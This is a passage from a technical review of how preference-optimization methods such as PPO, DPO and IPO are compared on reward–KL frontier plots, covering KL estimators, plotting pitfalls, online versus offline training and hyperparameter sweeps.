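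In the experiment by Amini and colleagues, such responses were often negative reviews, which the model had readily produced before training. The correction made the estimate far noisier and also biased it. They attribute the bias to numerical instability, but rare responses may also have contributed. When a sample contains none of the extreme ones, p/π is close to zero for most of its responses, and the correction lowers the estimate by up to 1 nat.

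Many training libraries offer a version of this estimator under the name K3, with the plain log-ratio as K1. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) define K3 token by token, applying the correction to each token's probability ratio and adding up the results. A single token's ratio is rarely as extreme as a whole response's, and they describe this K3 as having lower variance than K1. The bad result in the table applies to the whole-response version. If a paper says only "K3", readers can't tell which version it used.

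Amini and colleagues' Rao–Blackwellized estimator is the most accurate in the table. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds these values up. The plain estimator uses only the token that the policy sampled, so it also varies with that random choice. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is unbiased and never negative. It needs the full distribution at each position, about 50,000 probabilities for GPT-2, but the models compute those anyway. It reduces the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of responses would.

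Amini and colleagues state that their estimator never has a higher variance than the plain one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives an artificial counterexample with two-token responses. The plain log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69 nats, for every response, so its variance is zero. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is either 0.14 or 1.24, with equal probability. The plain estimator's errors at the two positions cancel exactly, and averaging out the randomness at each position separately destroys the cancellation. On the IMDb task, the same paper reproduces the improvement and adds to it slightly by fitting the strength of the adjustment, which lowers the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90 with one sample. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator is still a good default for measuring a frontier.

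### Measuring KL and penalizing it

Most training methods also estimate KL divergence during training to penalize it, and an estimator that works for measurement can fail when used this way. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that several open-source projects differentiate a KL estimate as if it were the KL divergence itself. This is generally wrong, because changing the model also changes which responses it samples, and the derivative of the estimate ignores that.

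If K1, the plain log-ratio, is added to the loss and differentiated, its expected gradient is exactly zero. The penalty then adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference, so sweeping β doesn't vary how conservative the method is. Shah and colleagues trained two models on math problems this way, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every value except 0.1. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient, and those runs were stable. K3 has a biased gradient in both places. Training collapsed with K3 in the reward but stayed stable with K3 in the loss, which is how GRPO, a popular relative of PPO, uses it.

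The estimator used in the training loop is therefore part of the method that a frontier plot compares. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain gradient estimator and 18 with their Rao–Blackwellized one, at β between 0.01 and 0.1. On a single Pareto front drawn over all 36, models trained with the new estimator supplied 76% of the points, and 95% of those below KL 5. Both groups used the same algorithm and reward, so a paper could have given them different names and reported that a new method beat an old one. These shares don't show how much higher one curve is than the other. In a different setting, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found no measurable gain from the Rao–Blackwellized estimator to justify its added complexity.

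### Whole responses or single tokens

Some papers report KL divergence per response and others per token. The two are easy to confuse because the divergence for a response equals the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues plot the sum. A divergence of 10 nats per response is 0.2 nats per token if responses have 50 tokens, and 0.05 if they have 200. Readers need the response length to convert one figure into the other.

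Preference optimization often makes responses longer, and then measuring KL per token instead of per response can reverse which of two checkpoints appears further from the reference policy. Suppose a run goes from 10 nats at 50 tokens to 20 nats at 200 tokens. KL per response has doubled, but KL per token has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 nats, so on a per-token plot the model appears to move back toward the reference policy.

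There are also two ways to average over tokens. Suppose two responses each have a log-ratio of 2 nats, but one has 10 tokens and the other has 100. Dividing each log-ratio by its response's length and then averaging gives 0.11 nats per token, while dividing the total of 4 nats by the total of 110 tokens gives 0.036. The per-response sum avoids this ambiguity and matches the objective that the methods share, so it is the better default for the horizontal axis.

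### How the plot can mislead

Gao and colleagues' fitted curve has one gold reward for each KL divergence, but a real training run can pass through the same KL twice. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) show an example in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which tests a method called Attention Based Credit. The method spreads the reward model's score over the tokens of a response according to the reward model's attention to each token. On the IMDb task, it moved fairly steadily toward higher reward and higher KL. With ordinary PPO, which gives the whole score at the end of the response, the KL grew too large and then shrank as training converged. One possible cause is a penalty that tightens only after the KL has passed its target.

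Suppose such a run reaches KL 9 with a reward of 1.4, continues to KL 12 with a reward of 1.5, and then returns to KL 9 with a reward of 1.7. A rule that stops training at KL 9 ends the run at 1.4, a danger that Chan and colleagues warn about. Averaging the checkpoints near KL 9 gives 1.55, a reward the run never had at that KL, while the envelope correctly records 1.7. If the plotting software joins the points in order of KL, the hook becomes a zigzag that looks like noise. Joining them in training order, with an arrow or a few step numbers, keeps the hook visible.

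The plot that Chan and colleagues call a frontier shows the path each method took during training with its settings held fixed. Their method had a higher reward than the baseline at almost every KL value. This is good evidence about the paths, but trying a range of penalty strengths might have brought the baseline's best reward at each KL value closer to their method's.

Smoothing and averaging cause further problems when some runs fail. Chan and colleagues also varied the required length of the reviews, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. At the longer lengths, ordinary PPO often found a good policy and then lost it. The successful runs did about as well as runs with shorter reviews, but the failures lowered the mean. A smooth curve through these results falls between the successes and the failures, so it doesn't represent either group. The mean alone doesn't show how well the successful runs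 did, which matters to a developer who can do several runs, or how often runs fail, which matters to a developer who can do only one.

Failed runs can also be missing from the plot. Lu and colleagues plotted only models that converged, at β values from 0.025 to 1.0. They report DiscoPOP's failures outside that range only in the text. At a β of 0.01 it got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15, and at 2.5 and 5 training collapsed after a spike in the loss. A gap in one method's curve may mean that nobody tried those settings or that every attempt failed, and the difference matters to someone choosing a method.

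Even without failures, two methods seldom cover the same KL range, because their settings affect KL differently. If PPO's points lie between KL 3 and 12 and another method's lie between 1 and 6, the two can be compared only from 3 to 6. Extending both smoothed lines to 12 would be misleading, because the second method has no points above 6.

The kind of checkpoint plotted also affects the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues included intermediate checkpoints, whereas Lu and colleagues plotted one finished model for each β and averaged its results over ten rounds of sampling. Repeated sampling reduces the error on a point but doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. Either design can work if every method is treated the same way. If one method has 6 finished models and another has 60 checkpoints, the second has many more chances at a lucky high score. Mixing finished models with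 intermediate checkpoints can distort a plot of proxy reward even within one method, since Gao and colleagues found that penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones at the same KL.

The choice of reward on the vertical axis also affects what a frontier plot can show. Chan and colleagues and Amini and colleagues both plot the reward that training optimized. This is the right choice for comparing how efficiently methods optimize their objective, but it can't reveal overoptimization. In the three-response example earlier, the policy at β = 0.25 would have the highest point on a proxy plot, although its gold reward had already dropped below the reference policy's. Chan and colleagues tested quality separately on a dialogue task, where an automatic judge preferred their model's responses to the PPO baseline's 69% of the time, but that comparison of two finished models doesn't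 account for KL.

Sentiment plots from different papers cannot be compared directly either, even though the task is nominally the same. Chan and colleagues score a review by the difference between the classifier's raw outputs for positive and negative, while Amini and colleagues use only the positive output. The models and classifiers also differ. A reward of 7 at KL 5 in one paper is therefore not comparable to the same values in another, and comparing a new method with an old one requires rerunning both under the same conditions.

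## Which published rankings hold along the whole curve?

The best-supported ranking places online training above offline training. Online methods such as PPO train on responses that the current model generates, while offline methods, normally including DPO, train on a fixed set of responses. Rankings among offline losses such as DPO, IPO and SLiC are much less reliable, because these losses reach similar peaks once researchers sweep β widely enough.

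### Online against offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so the runs differed mainly in where their responses came from. The gold evaluator, an 11-billion-parameter preference model that predicts which of two responses is better, relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.

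The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online runs first fitted a proxy preference model of the same size to the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on the result. Online training therefore had no extra access to the gold evaluator, so it wasn't obvious that it should win. In most comparisons of online and offline reinforcement learning, the online learner has a clear advantage because it receives the true reward.

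Gold reward was the win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. It rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for both online and offline training. At equal KL, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. This supports a better curve overall for online training, but not the strict dominance at every KL level that was claimed for DPO over PPO on movie reviews.

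The tuning makes online training's lead more convincing. Tang and colleagues used one online configuration throughout, with 4,000 steps, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a β of 0.1. For offline training, they pooled results from up to 18 combinations of three learning rates, three values of β and two run lengths (4,000 and 20,000 steps). Adding runs can raise the envelope but never lower it, so this design favored offline training. The online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarization, but the lead was also large on the helpfulness dialogues, where Tang and colleagues did no such tuning.

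Measurement error was fairly small. With 2,048 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.1 percentage points. The KL estimates use one response to each of 256 prompts, so by the earlier rule of thumb their error is about 0.3 nats at KL 10. These errors don't include variation between training runs.

Comparing methods at equal KL does not account for compute, though. Online training needs extra compute to fit a proxy and sample new responses, so someone with a fixed amount of compute could still reasonably choose an offline method.

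### Explanations for the online advantage

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap. One was that an online run covers a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset. To test this, they saved every batch from an online run, about 128,000 pairs, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the batches in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences caused by hardware. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the original dataset, even when they tried several learning rates and values of β.

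Both runs had the same responses and labels, so coverage alone can't explain the gap. The order matters because, in the original sequence, each pair comes from roughly the policy that is about to learn from it. The match doesn't have to be exact, since light shuffling left performance about the same and only heavier shuffling reduced it.

Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, since the shuffled data brought offline training much closer to the online result. But a developer can't use this to avoid the online run, because the shuffled data has to be collected from that run.

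Another explanation was that the original responses were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and used the gold evaluator to label them. Offline training on these better responses improved only slightly on the reference policy, and its win rate stayed low. In theory, an offline loss should produce a policy somewhat better than the one that wrote the data, but here the resulting policy was much worse. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response.

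Offline training did better when one response in each pair came from the reference policy and the other from the online policy at step 800 than when both came from the online policy, at steps 800 and 4,000. The original pairs were also hard to beat. They resembled the reference policy's output because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that policy on them. A large difference in quality between the two responses was not enough. Offline data therefore seem to help most when they resemble what the model already writes, since the first updates are then close to online training.

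Classification accuracy only partly explains why online training did better. An offline policy can be used as a classifier by picking the response with the higher log-ratio. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy, while the proxy preference models used in online training reached about 70% to 90% on their training pairs, so online training did have the more accurate classifier. But among the offline runs, accuracy on the preference data had little correlation with win rate. The online policies also wrote better responses than the offline ones, even though they classified the original pairs correctly less than half the time.

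That correlation doesn't rule out that the proxy's more accurate labels helped online training. The shuffling experiment is better evidence that these labels were not enough to produce the advantage on their own, because offline training still fell behind when the shuffled pairs carried the same proxy labels.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the form of the loss was responsible for the gap. They replaced IPO, a contrastive loss that raises one response's probability relative to another's, with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, which they call Best-of-2. The online advantage remained on two datasets but disappeared on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did slightly better at high KL. With this loss, shuffled online data performed about as well as online training, so coverage explains much more of the gap than it did for IPO.

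Model size was the remaining possible explanation. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. When offline training used shuffled online data, the gap closed faster on two of the three datasets tested. "Best possible" performance meant the 90th percentile over all experiments of each kind. Poor settings in a sweep can lower that percentile, so a wide offline sweep could make offline training look worse than its true peak.

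The evidence therefore favors training on fresh responses, at least with IPO. But regularly replacing an offline dataset with new responses from the current model is close to online training. Tang and colleagues mention concurrent experiments in which online training gave no clear gain because the offline data already covered the reward model's highest-scoring responses. They did not use state-of-the-art models, and they evaluated on training prompts, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current systems.

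### Do the offline losses differ?

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same group, provides the broadest comparison of offline losses. It shows that DPO, IPO and SLiC belong to one family. Each method minimizes the average of some function f(z), where z = βρ and ρ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the other. The family also includes other functions from the classification literature.

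Near the reference policy, where ρ is small,

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·β²ρ².

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term favors a wider margin between the responses. The last term penalizes a wide margin, which keeps the policy near the reference. For a single pair, this approximation is lowest at ρ = 1/(kβ), where k is f″(0) divided by the absolute value of f′(0). A larger k means stronger regularization at the same β. The values of k below follow from the formulas.

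| Loss | f(z) | k | Effect on a pair whose margin is already large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.5 | Widens it more and more weakly |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 1 | Narrows it |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | None |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | 1 | Widens it more and more weakly |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | None |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | 0.5 | Widens it more and more weakly |

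This suggests that DPO needs about twice IPO's β for the same restraint near the reference policy. The approximation doesn't help with the hinge loss, which is a straight line near zero and gets all its restraint from the point where it becomes flat.

Tang and colleagues compared all six losses on Reddit summaries, again with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold evaluator. They trained with each loss at a range of β values and two learning rates (10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁵). Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000. The six losses had similar curves, reaching similar peak win rates at similar levels of KL. The exponential loss peaked slightly higher, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

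No loss had a clear lead at the peak or along the rest of the curve, but a table with one model per loss could easily have shown one. The squared loss (IPO) and the truncated squared loss did best at a β of about 1, while most of the others did best at about 10. Training every loss at β = 1 would have tested IPO near its best setting and several others below theirs.

The best β also differed more than the approximation predicts. The approximation implies a factor of two between DPO and IPO, and no difference between the squared and exponential losses, since both have k = 1. The last column of the table probably explains much of the discrepancy. Once a pair's margin is large enough, the squared loss pushes it back down and the truncated squared loss stops affecting it, whereas the exponential loss always pushes it wider. However, the best β values are rough, and a separate breakdown for DPO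 put its best overall performance nearer to 1 than 10.

That breakdown also showed how β and training time combine. At β = 0.01, DPO quickly reached a high KL, which hurt its win rate. At β = 100, it stayed so close to the reference policy that it had trouble reaching the best win rates. Between these extremes, the points from successive β values joined end to end in what looked like a single curve. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they varied PPO's KL penalty. For DPO too, β seems mainly to affect how far along the curve a run gets in a given number of steps.

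A second test used a prompted PaLM 2, one of Google's language models, to judge 2,000 summaries. The losses again did about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the loss. The best β values were between 0.1 and 1, lower than in the first experiment, so a β that works well in one set-up may not suit another, even for the same task.

### Why β controls KL only loosely

Offline losses penalize large margins on responses in the dataset, while KL divergence depends on the responses that the trained policy gives. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the average squared margin matches the gradient of the KL divergence if the responses come from the current policy. With responses from a fixed dataset, the two gradients no longer match once the policy has moved away from the reference.

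In the summarization runs with the squared loss, the squared-margin penalty and the KL divergence rose together at larger β values. The penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and KL from about 0.3 to 32 nats, so a small absolute change in the penalty came with a much larger change in KL. At small β values, where regularization was weak, this relationship was much less clear, and the losses were hard to tell apart by their median KL. At large β, the squared and truncated squared losses stayed closest to the reference policy.

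Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a related problem. An offline loss can have many solutions that fit the data equally well, and some of them give high probability to responses that never appear in the data. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains one comparison in which A beats B and another in which B beats A, but none that include C. The DPO loss then depends only on the difference between the policy's log-ratios for A and B.

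Suppose the reference policy gives each of three responses, A, B and C, a probability of 1/3. Leaving the policy unchanged minimizes the loss. Giving A and B a probability of 1/2 each also minimizes it, as does moving all the probability to C, in the limit. The KL divergences of these three policies are 0, 0.41 and 1.10 nats. The loss would be the same whether C was excellent or terrible. A low training loss therefore doesn't show how far a model has moved or whether its responses have improved.

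This also held in real training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was strongly related to win rate. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relationship with win rate, but only because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared within each model size. Similarly, in the online–offline study, more accurate offline policies were not noticeably better at writing responses.

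### Is IPO an exception?

The main evidence for ranking one offline loss above the others comes from the same experiments by Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, but IPO overoptimized less and stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β.

Staying closer to the reference model could account for at least part of IPO's apparent robustness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that IPO and DPO share the same curve of win rate against KL, which peaks at KL 20. At the smallest β in the sweep, IPO reaches KL 20 and DPO reaches KL 80. As β decreases, DPO's win rate rises and then falls, while IPO's only rises. This wouldn't show that IPO resists overoptimization, because a smaller β would have taken it past the same peak. The similar curves in *Generalized Preference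 Optimization* make this explanation plausible. A fair test would lower IPO's β until its runs reached as high a KL as DPO's.

The individual points are also too noisy to support a fine ranking. Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts for each evaluation, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. At that sample size, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points for a win rate near 50% and 4.4 points for the difference between two independent win rates. A gap of less than about 9 points between two checkpoints could therefore be chance. They also trained each configuration only once so that they could use their compute to test more configurations. The overall shape of the curves is much more reliable than the order of any two points because it draws on many points.

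Many of the loosely constrained runs had their best measured checkpoint a quarter of the way through an epoch. With a batch size of 128, one epoch was about 720 steps, so this checkpoint came at about step 180, roughly 30 steps after the 150-step learning rate warmup ended. There were only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peak may have come earlier.

Model size affected the curves more clearly than the choice of loss did. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model did much worse than the two larger models. It reached a much higher KL, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. This held for all three losses, so comparing DPO at one size with IPO at another would mostly measure the effect of size.

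Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL, to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm the hump and suggest that d is a better scale than KL for fitting it, but they don't establish this particular formula.

DPO and SLiC showed similar overoptimization in a smaller check with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogues. The hump is therefore not limited to the Pythia models or to summarization.

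### Methods that claim less overoptimization

Some variants of DPO aim to change the shape of the curve. One adds a length penalty, because DPO models tend to write increasingly long responses without a matching gain in quality. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested it on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

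The length penalty gave higher win rates when they were corrected for length. Without that correction, it did worse than standard training in what the paper calls the "lower KL constraint region". This most likely means the runs with the weakest constraint, since the paper adds that the penalty may even make overoptimization worse. Whether length regularization helps therefore depends on both the KL level and whether the evaluator corrects for length.

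They also measured how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio. Length predicted it much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. Length is only one of these features, which may be why penalizing it didn't remove the hump.

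A more recent variant tries to make old responses act like fresh ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the loss for each pair by a weight:

[π(A|x)/p(A|x)] · [π(B|x)/p(B|x)],

where A and B are the two responses. The weight is large if the current policy would be likely to write both responses and small if it wouldn't. If the responses came from the reference policy, and both policies can produce the same set of responses, the weighted loss equals on average the loss on new responses from the current policy. The weights can become extreme, so the method caps them.

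Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. They trained for two epochs at several values of β, with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. This confirms the early peaks reported in 2024 on a newer model and with repeated runs. The importance-weighted version did not decline, and its KL leveled off at about 30 nats (a d of about 5.5).

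The weights may explain why it stopped. Offline training tends to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one, and both 2024 studies that measured this found it. If the log-ratio of each response has fallen to −3, the weight is exp(−6), or about 0.0025, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the average ratio fell during training and compare the effect to early stopping.

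The method could therefore be following DPO's curve and stopping at a good point, or it could be following a higher curve. At β = 0.01, it ended with a higher win rate and a much lower KL than DPO's final checkpoint, but it should be compared with DPO's earlier checkpoints at that lower KL. At β = 0.1, it had a higher win rate but also a higher KL, so this result doesn't show which method is better at equal KL either.

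Nguyen and colleagues report that their method has the highest average win rate at each regularization strength, and they interpret their curves as showing that it uses KL more efficiently. Their results are good evidence that the method is more stable and gives a better final model in their set-up, but weaker evidence that it beats DPO at every KL level. The cap on the weights gave the method an extra setting to adjust. The cap with the best win rate, about 92%, also produced the highest KL, so the cap partly controls how far a run moves from the reference model.

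χPO, a variant that adds a different divergence penalty to the usual KL one, also avoided overoptimization at β = 0.01. So the experiment doesn't show that importance weighting is necessary, even if it works well.

The choice of evaluator can reverse rankings in this comparison too. On Anthropic's dialogues, with the same β for every method, DPO with a length penalty had the second-highest win rate of five methods according to a learned reward model (83.9%) but the lowest according to GPT-4 (58.0%). Plotting win rates against KL divergence wouldn't resolve such a disagreement, because each evaluator would have its own curve.

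### KL-regularized Q-learning and PPO

Two online methods can also end up on nearly the same curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) introduces an algorithm called KLQ, which learns the value of each possible next token. It writes that value as

β · log[π(token)/p(token)] + V,

where both probabilities depend on the text so far, and V is a learned estimate of how good that text is. Training reduces the squared error between this value and an estimate based on sampled responses and their rewards. Since the policy π is part of the formula, improving the value estimate changes the policy as well.

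The paper proves that KLQ's exact updates match those of a modified PPO, even though KLQ and PPO look quite different. This version of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the recent policy. The proof covers idealized updates, and the penalty would have zero strength in the experiments' setting. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect KLQ and PPO to behave similarly but doesn't guarantee it.

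The team compared KLQ and PPO by training Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, with 75,000 episodes per run. They swept the penalty strength to draw each method's frontier and wrote that the differences between the frontiers "mostly appear to be due to noise". The curves went up and down irregularly, which supports this reading. Both methods used default settings that others had chosen for PPO, so KLQ might improve with its own tuning.

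When GPT-4o mini compared the responses directly, however, KLQ beat PPO at every penalty strength on both datasets. This could reflect a real difference that the reward model didn't capture, since the frontier plot shows only proxy reward. But the test used only 32 prompts at each strength, with each pair of responses judged in both orders, for 64 judgments in total. The standard error would be about 6 percentage points if all 64 were independent, and about 9 if the judge always gave the same verdict in both orders.

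The consistent direction is more persuasive than any single result, but less so than it seems, because every comparison on a dataset used the same 32 prompts. If those prompts happened to suit KLQ, it could win at every penalty strength. The comparisons also matched the two methods by penalty coefficient, not by KL, so a difference in how far the models had moved from the reference model could explain some of the preference.

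Other online methods have shown clearer differences, as when Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with fixed penalties on a plot of gold reward. The KLQ experiment would need the same kind of plot, with many more prompts, to show whether the judge's preference holds at equal KL.

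## How far do learning rate and tuning effort move the rankings?

Tuning can change a method's score by more than the gap between two good methods. In the clearest case, adding a β to an offline loss called ASFT and tuning it raised the method's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 percentage points. The ranking of methods with similar best scores therefore depends heavily on how well each was tuned, though a few larger differences have remained after careful tuning.

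### What sets how far a run goes

A run's distance from the reference policy depends on its learning rate, number of steps, batch size and β. Training usually uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Each step therefore moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate or less, whatever the scale of the loss. Over a whole run, a parameter can move at most roughly the learning rate times the number of steps.

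Batch size matters partly because it sets the number of steps in an epoch. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained on 61,135 preference pairs in batches of 128, or 478 steps per epoch. Batches of 256 would halve that to 239, so at the same learning rate the model could move only about half as far.

Close to the reference policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the parameters have moved. If successive updates point in the same direction, doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps quadruples the KL. Gao and colleagues saw this quadratic growth in PPO without a KL penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried learning rates from 3·10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and by this rule a run at the highest rate would reach 11 times the KL of a run at the lowest. On method A's invented curve, that could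 raise KL from 2 to 22 and the gold reward from 1.22 to 1.79.

β holds a DPO run back only after it has gone some distance. The pull from a preference pair is proportional to σ(−β · margin), where the margin is the difference between the two log-ratios. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.05 once β times the margin reaches 3. With a β of 0.1 that happens at a margin of 30 nats, and with a β of 0.01 at 300. A short run with a low learning rate may never get that far, and then changing β makes little difference.

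Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted each run's win rate against its learning rate divided by β. This ratio is high when a run combines a high learning rate with a weak constraint to stay close to the reference model. For each method, the relationship was similar for Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, apart from small shifts.

Equal β doesn't mean equal distance, partly because β has different units in different losses. DPO uses the total log-probability of a response, while SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy, uses the average per token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best values Gorbatovski and colleagues found were 0.003 for DPO and 1 for SimPO. For a 300-token response, a β of 0.003 on the total equals a β of 0.9 on the average, so the two best values are nearly the same in common units. Training both methods at a β of 0.1 would give DPO 33 times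 its best value and SimPO a tenth of its own.

Settings don't transfer well between models and tasks either. DPO's best β was 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, but 0.1 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems.

### Moving along a curve or changing it

A new setting can raise a model's score by ending the run at a better point on the same reward–KL curve, or by giving the model more reward at the same KL. The distinction matters when a paper compares a tuned method with an untuned baseline. If the baseline was trained past its peak, an earlier checkpoint may recover most of what tuning would have gained, but if tuning would have increased reward at the same KL, no checkpoint from the untuned run can provide that gain.

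In the PPO and DPO sweeps described earlier, β mostly moved runs along one curve. The learning rate can also shift the curve itself. Each update is computed from a small batch, so it has a useful part and a random part, and the random part adds KL without adding reward on average. With a high learning rate, the model covers the same distance in fewer steps, so the random parts have fewer chances to cancel. Suppose a run of method A reaches KL 4, but 1 nat of that comes from random movement. Its gold reward is then about 1.35, the curve's value at KL 3, instead of 1.45. Larger batches make each update less random, so batch size can raise the curve as well as change the number of steps.

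β can also change the curve, because it affects which pairs the model learns from. *ξ-DPO* (2026) makes this argument about SimPO. Take one pair in which the model already favors the preferred response by 0.5 nats per token, and another in which it favors the wrong response by the same amount. Leaving aside SimPO's extra margin term, the wrongly ordered pair pulls on the model 1.6 times as strongly as the other at a β of 1, and 148 times as strongly at a β of 10. A high β makes training concentrate on the model's mistakes and almost ignore the pairs it already gets right. *ξ-DPO* blames this double role, as a gradient scale and a filter, for making SimPO's results so sensitive to β.

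Tuning studies often report only the best score for each method, which can't separate the two effects.

### A sweep of more than 3,500 runs

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared about 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs, using Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. The two tasks were Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. A learned reward model scored the outputs for both. For summaries, the paper also tested a rule-based reward that combined a length penalty with a measure of overlap with a reference text.

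Each algorithm had a grid of three learning rates, three KL penalty weights, and up to three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. The grids were therefore similar in size, with at most 27 combinations each, but they didn't necessarily tune every algorithm equally well.

The paper lists 48 best settings, covering 16 algorithms in three set-ups. In 33 of them, the learning rate was 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the stated grid. Another 9 used 5·10⁻⁷, which the stated grid doesn't contain, 6 used 10⁻⁶, and none used 10⁻⁵. When the best value is at the edge of a grid, a better one may lie beyond it. Actor–critic, an older reinforcement learning method, did best at 10⁻⁶ every time, so the grid covered both sides of its optimum. DPO and GRPO did best at the grid's lowest value, 10⁻⁷, every time.

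The grid was also coarse. By the quadratic rule, a tenfold increase in learning rate multiplies KL by 100, enough to move a run from well before its peak to well past it. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the best learning rate differs between preference optimization methods and greatly affects benchmark scores. Its separate search for each method covered four values between 3·10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, all of which fit between two neighboring values in the stated grid of Spangher and colleagues.

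Spangher and colleagues conclude that the best runs tended to use small learning rates and weak KL penalties, and that combining a small learning rate with a strong penalty may restrain a model too much. The table supports the finding about learning rates better than the one about penalties. The lowest KL weight was best 17 times, the middle one 16 times and the highest 15 times, roughly as expected if the weight had no consistent effect. Most of the best runs may have moved too slowly for the penalty to matter, but confirming this would require KL measurements.

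For the final ranking, a larger Gemma model judged responses to 200 prompts, comparing each trained model with the model it started from.

| Win rate over the starting model | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online version) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

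With 200 prompts, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points around a win rate near 50%, and about ±9 points around the difference between two independent win rates as high as those of the top methods. The five leading methods on summaries are too close to rank. Deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each possible next token, clearly did worse than all of them. DPO's 11-point lead over PPO on summaries would be convincing if it were the only planned comparison. But 18 algorithms form 153 pairs, and some will differ by this much through luck. IPO's win rate fell from 69% to 51% between tasks, which sampling error can't easily explain, so even a precise ranking on summaries might not have carried over to dialogues.

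Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model with the better response in every comparison would win 70% of them, and a model with the better response in 70% would win 58%. A true gap of 25 points would shrink to 10. GRPO's 75% win rate is above the 70% maximum. This could be luck, or the judge may be more accurate when two responses differ a lot. The judge may also share some biases with the learned reward model used in training, since both are Gemma models.

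Spangher and colleagues first filtered runs by reward and text overlap, and they warn that some models earned high rewards after collapsing into repetitive output. In one published example, the summary is just the fragment "increa" repeated. Filtering partly by proxy reward can also favor runs that over-optimized it, and the comparison has no KL axis that would reveal this.

The results are useful for finding reasonable starting settings and ruling out weak methods, but they don't establish an order among the strong ones. They also provide little evidence about offline DPO, because the DPO tested here collected new preferences during training.

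### Giving every method the same stages and a β

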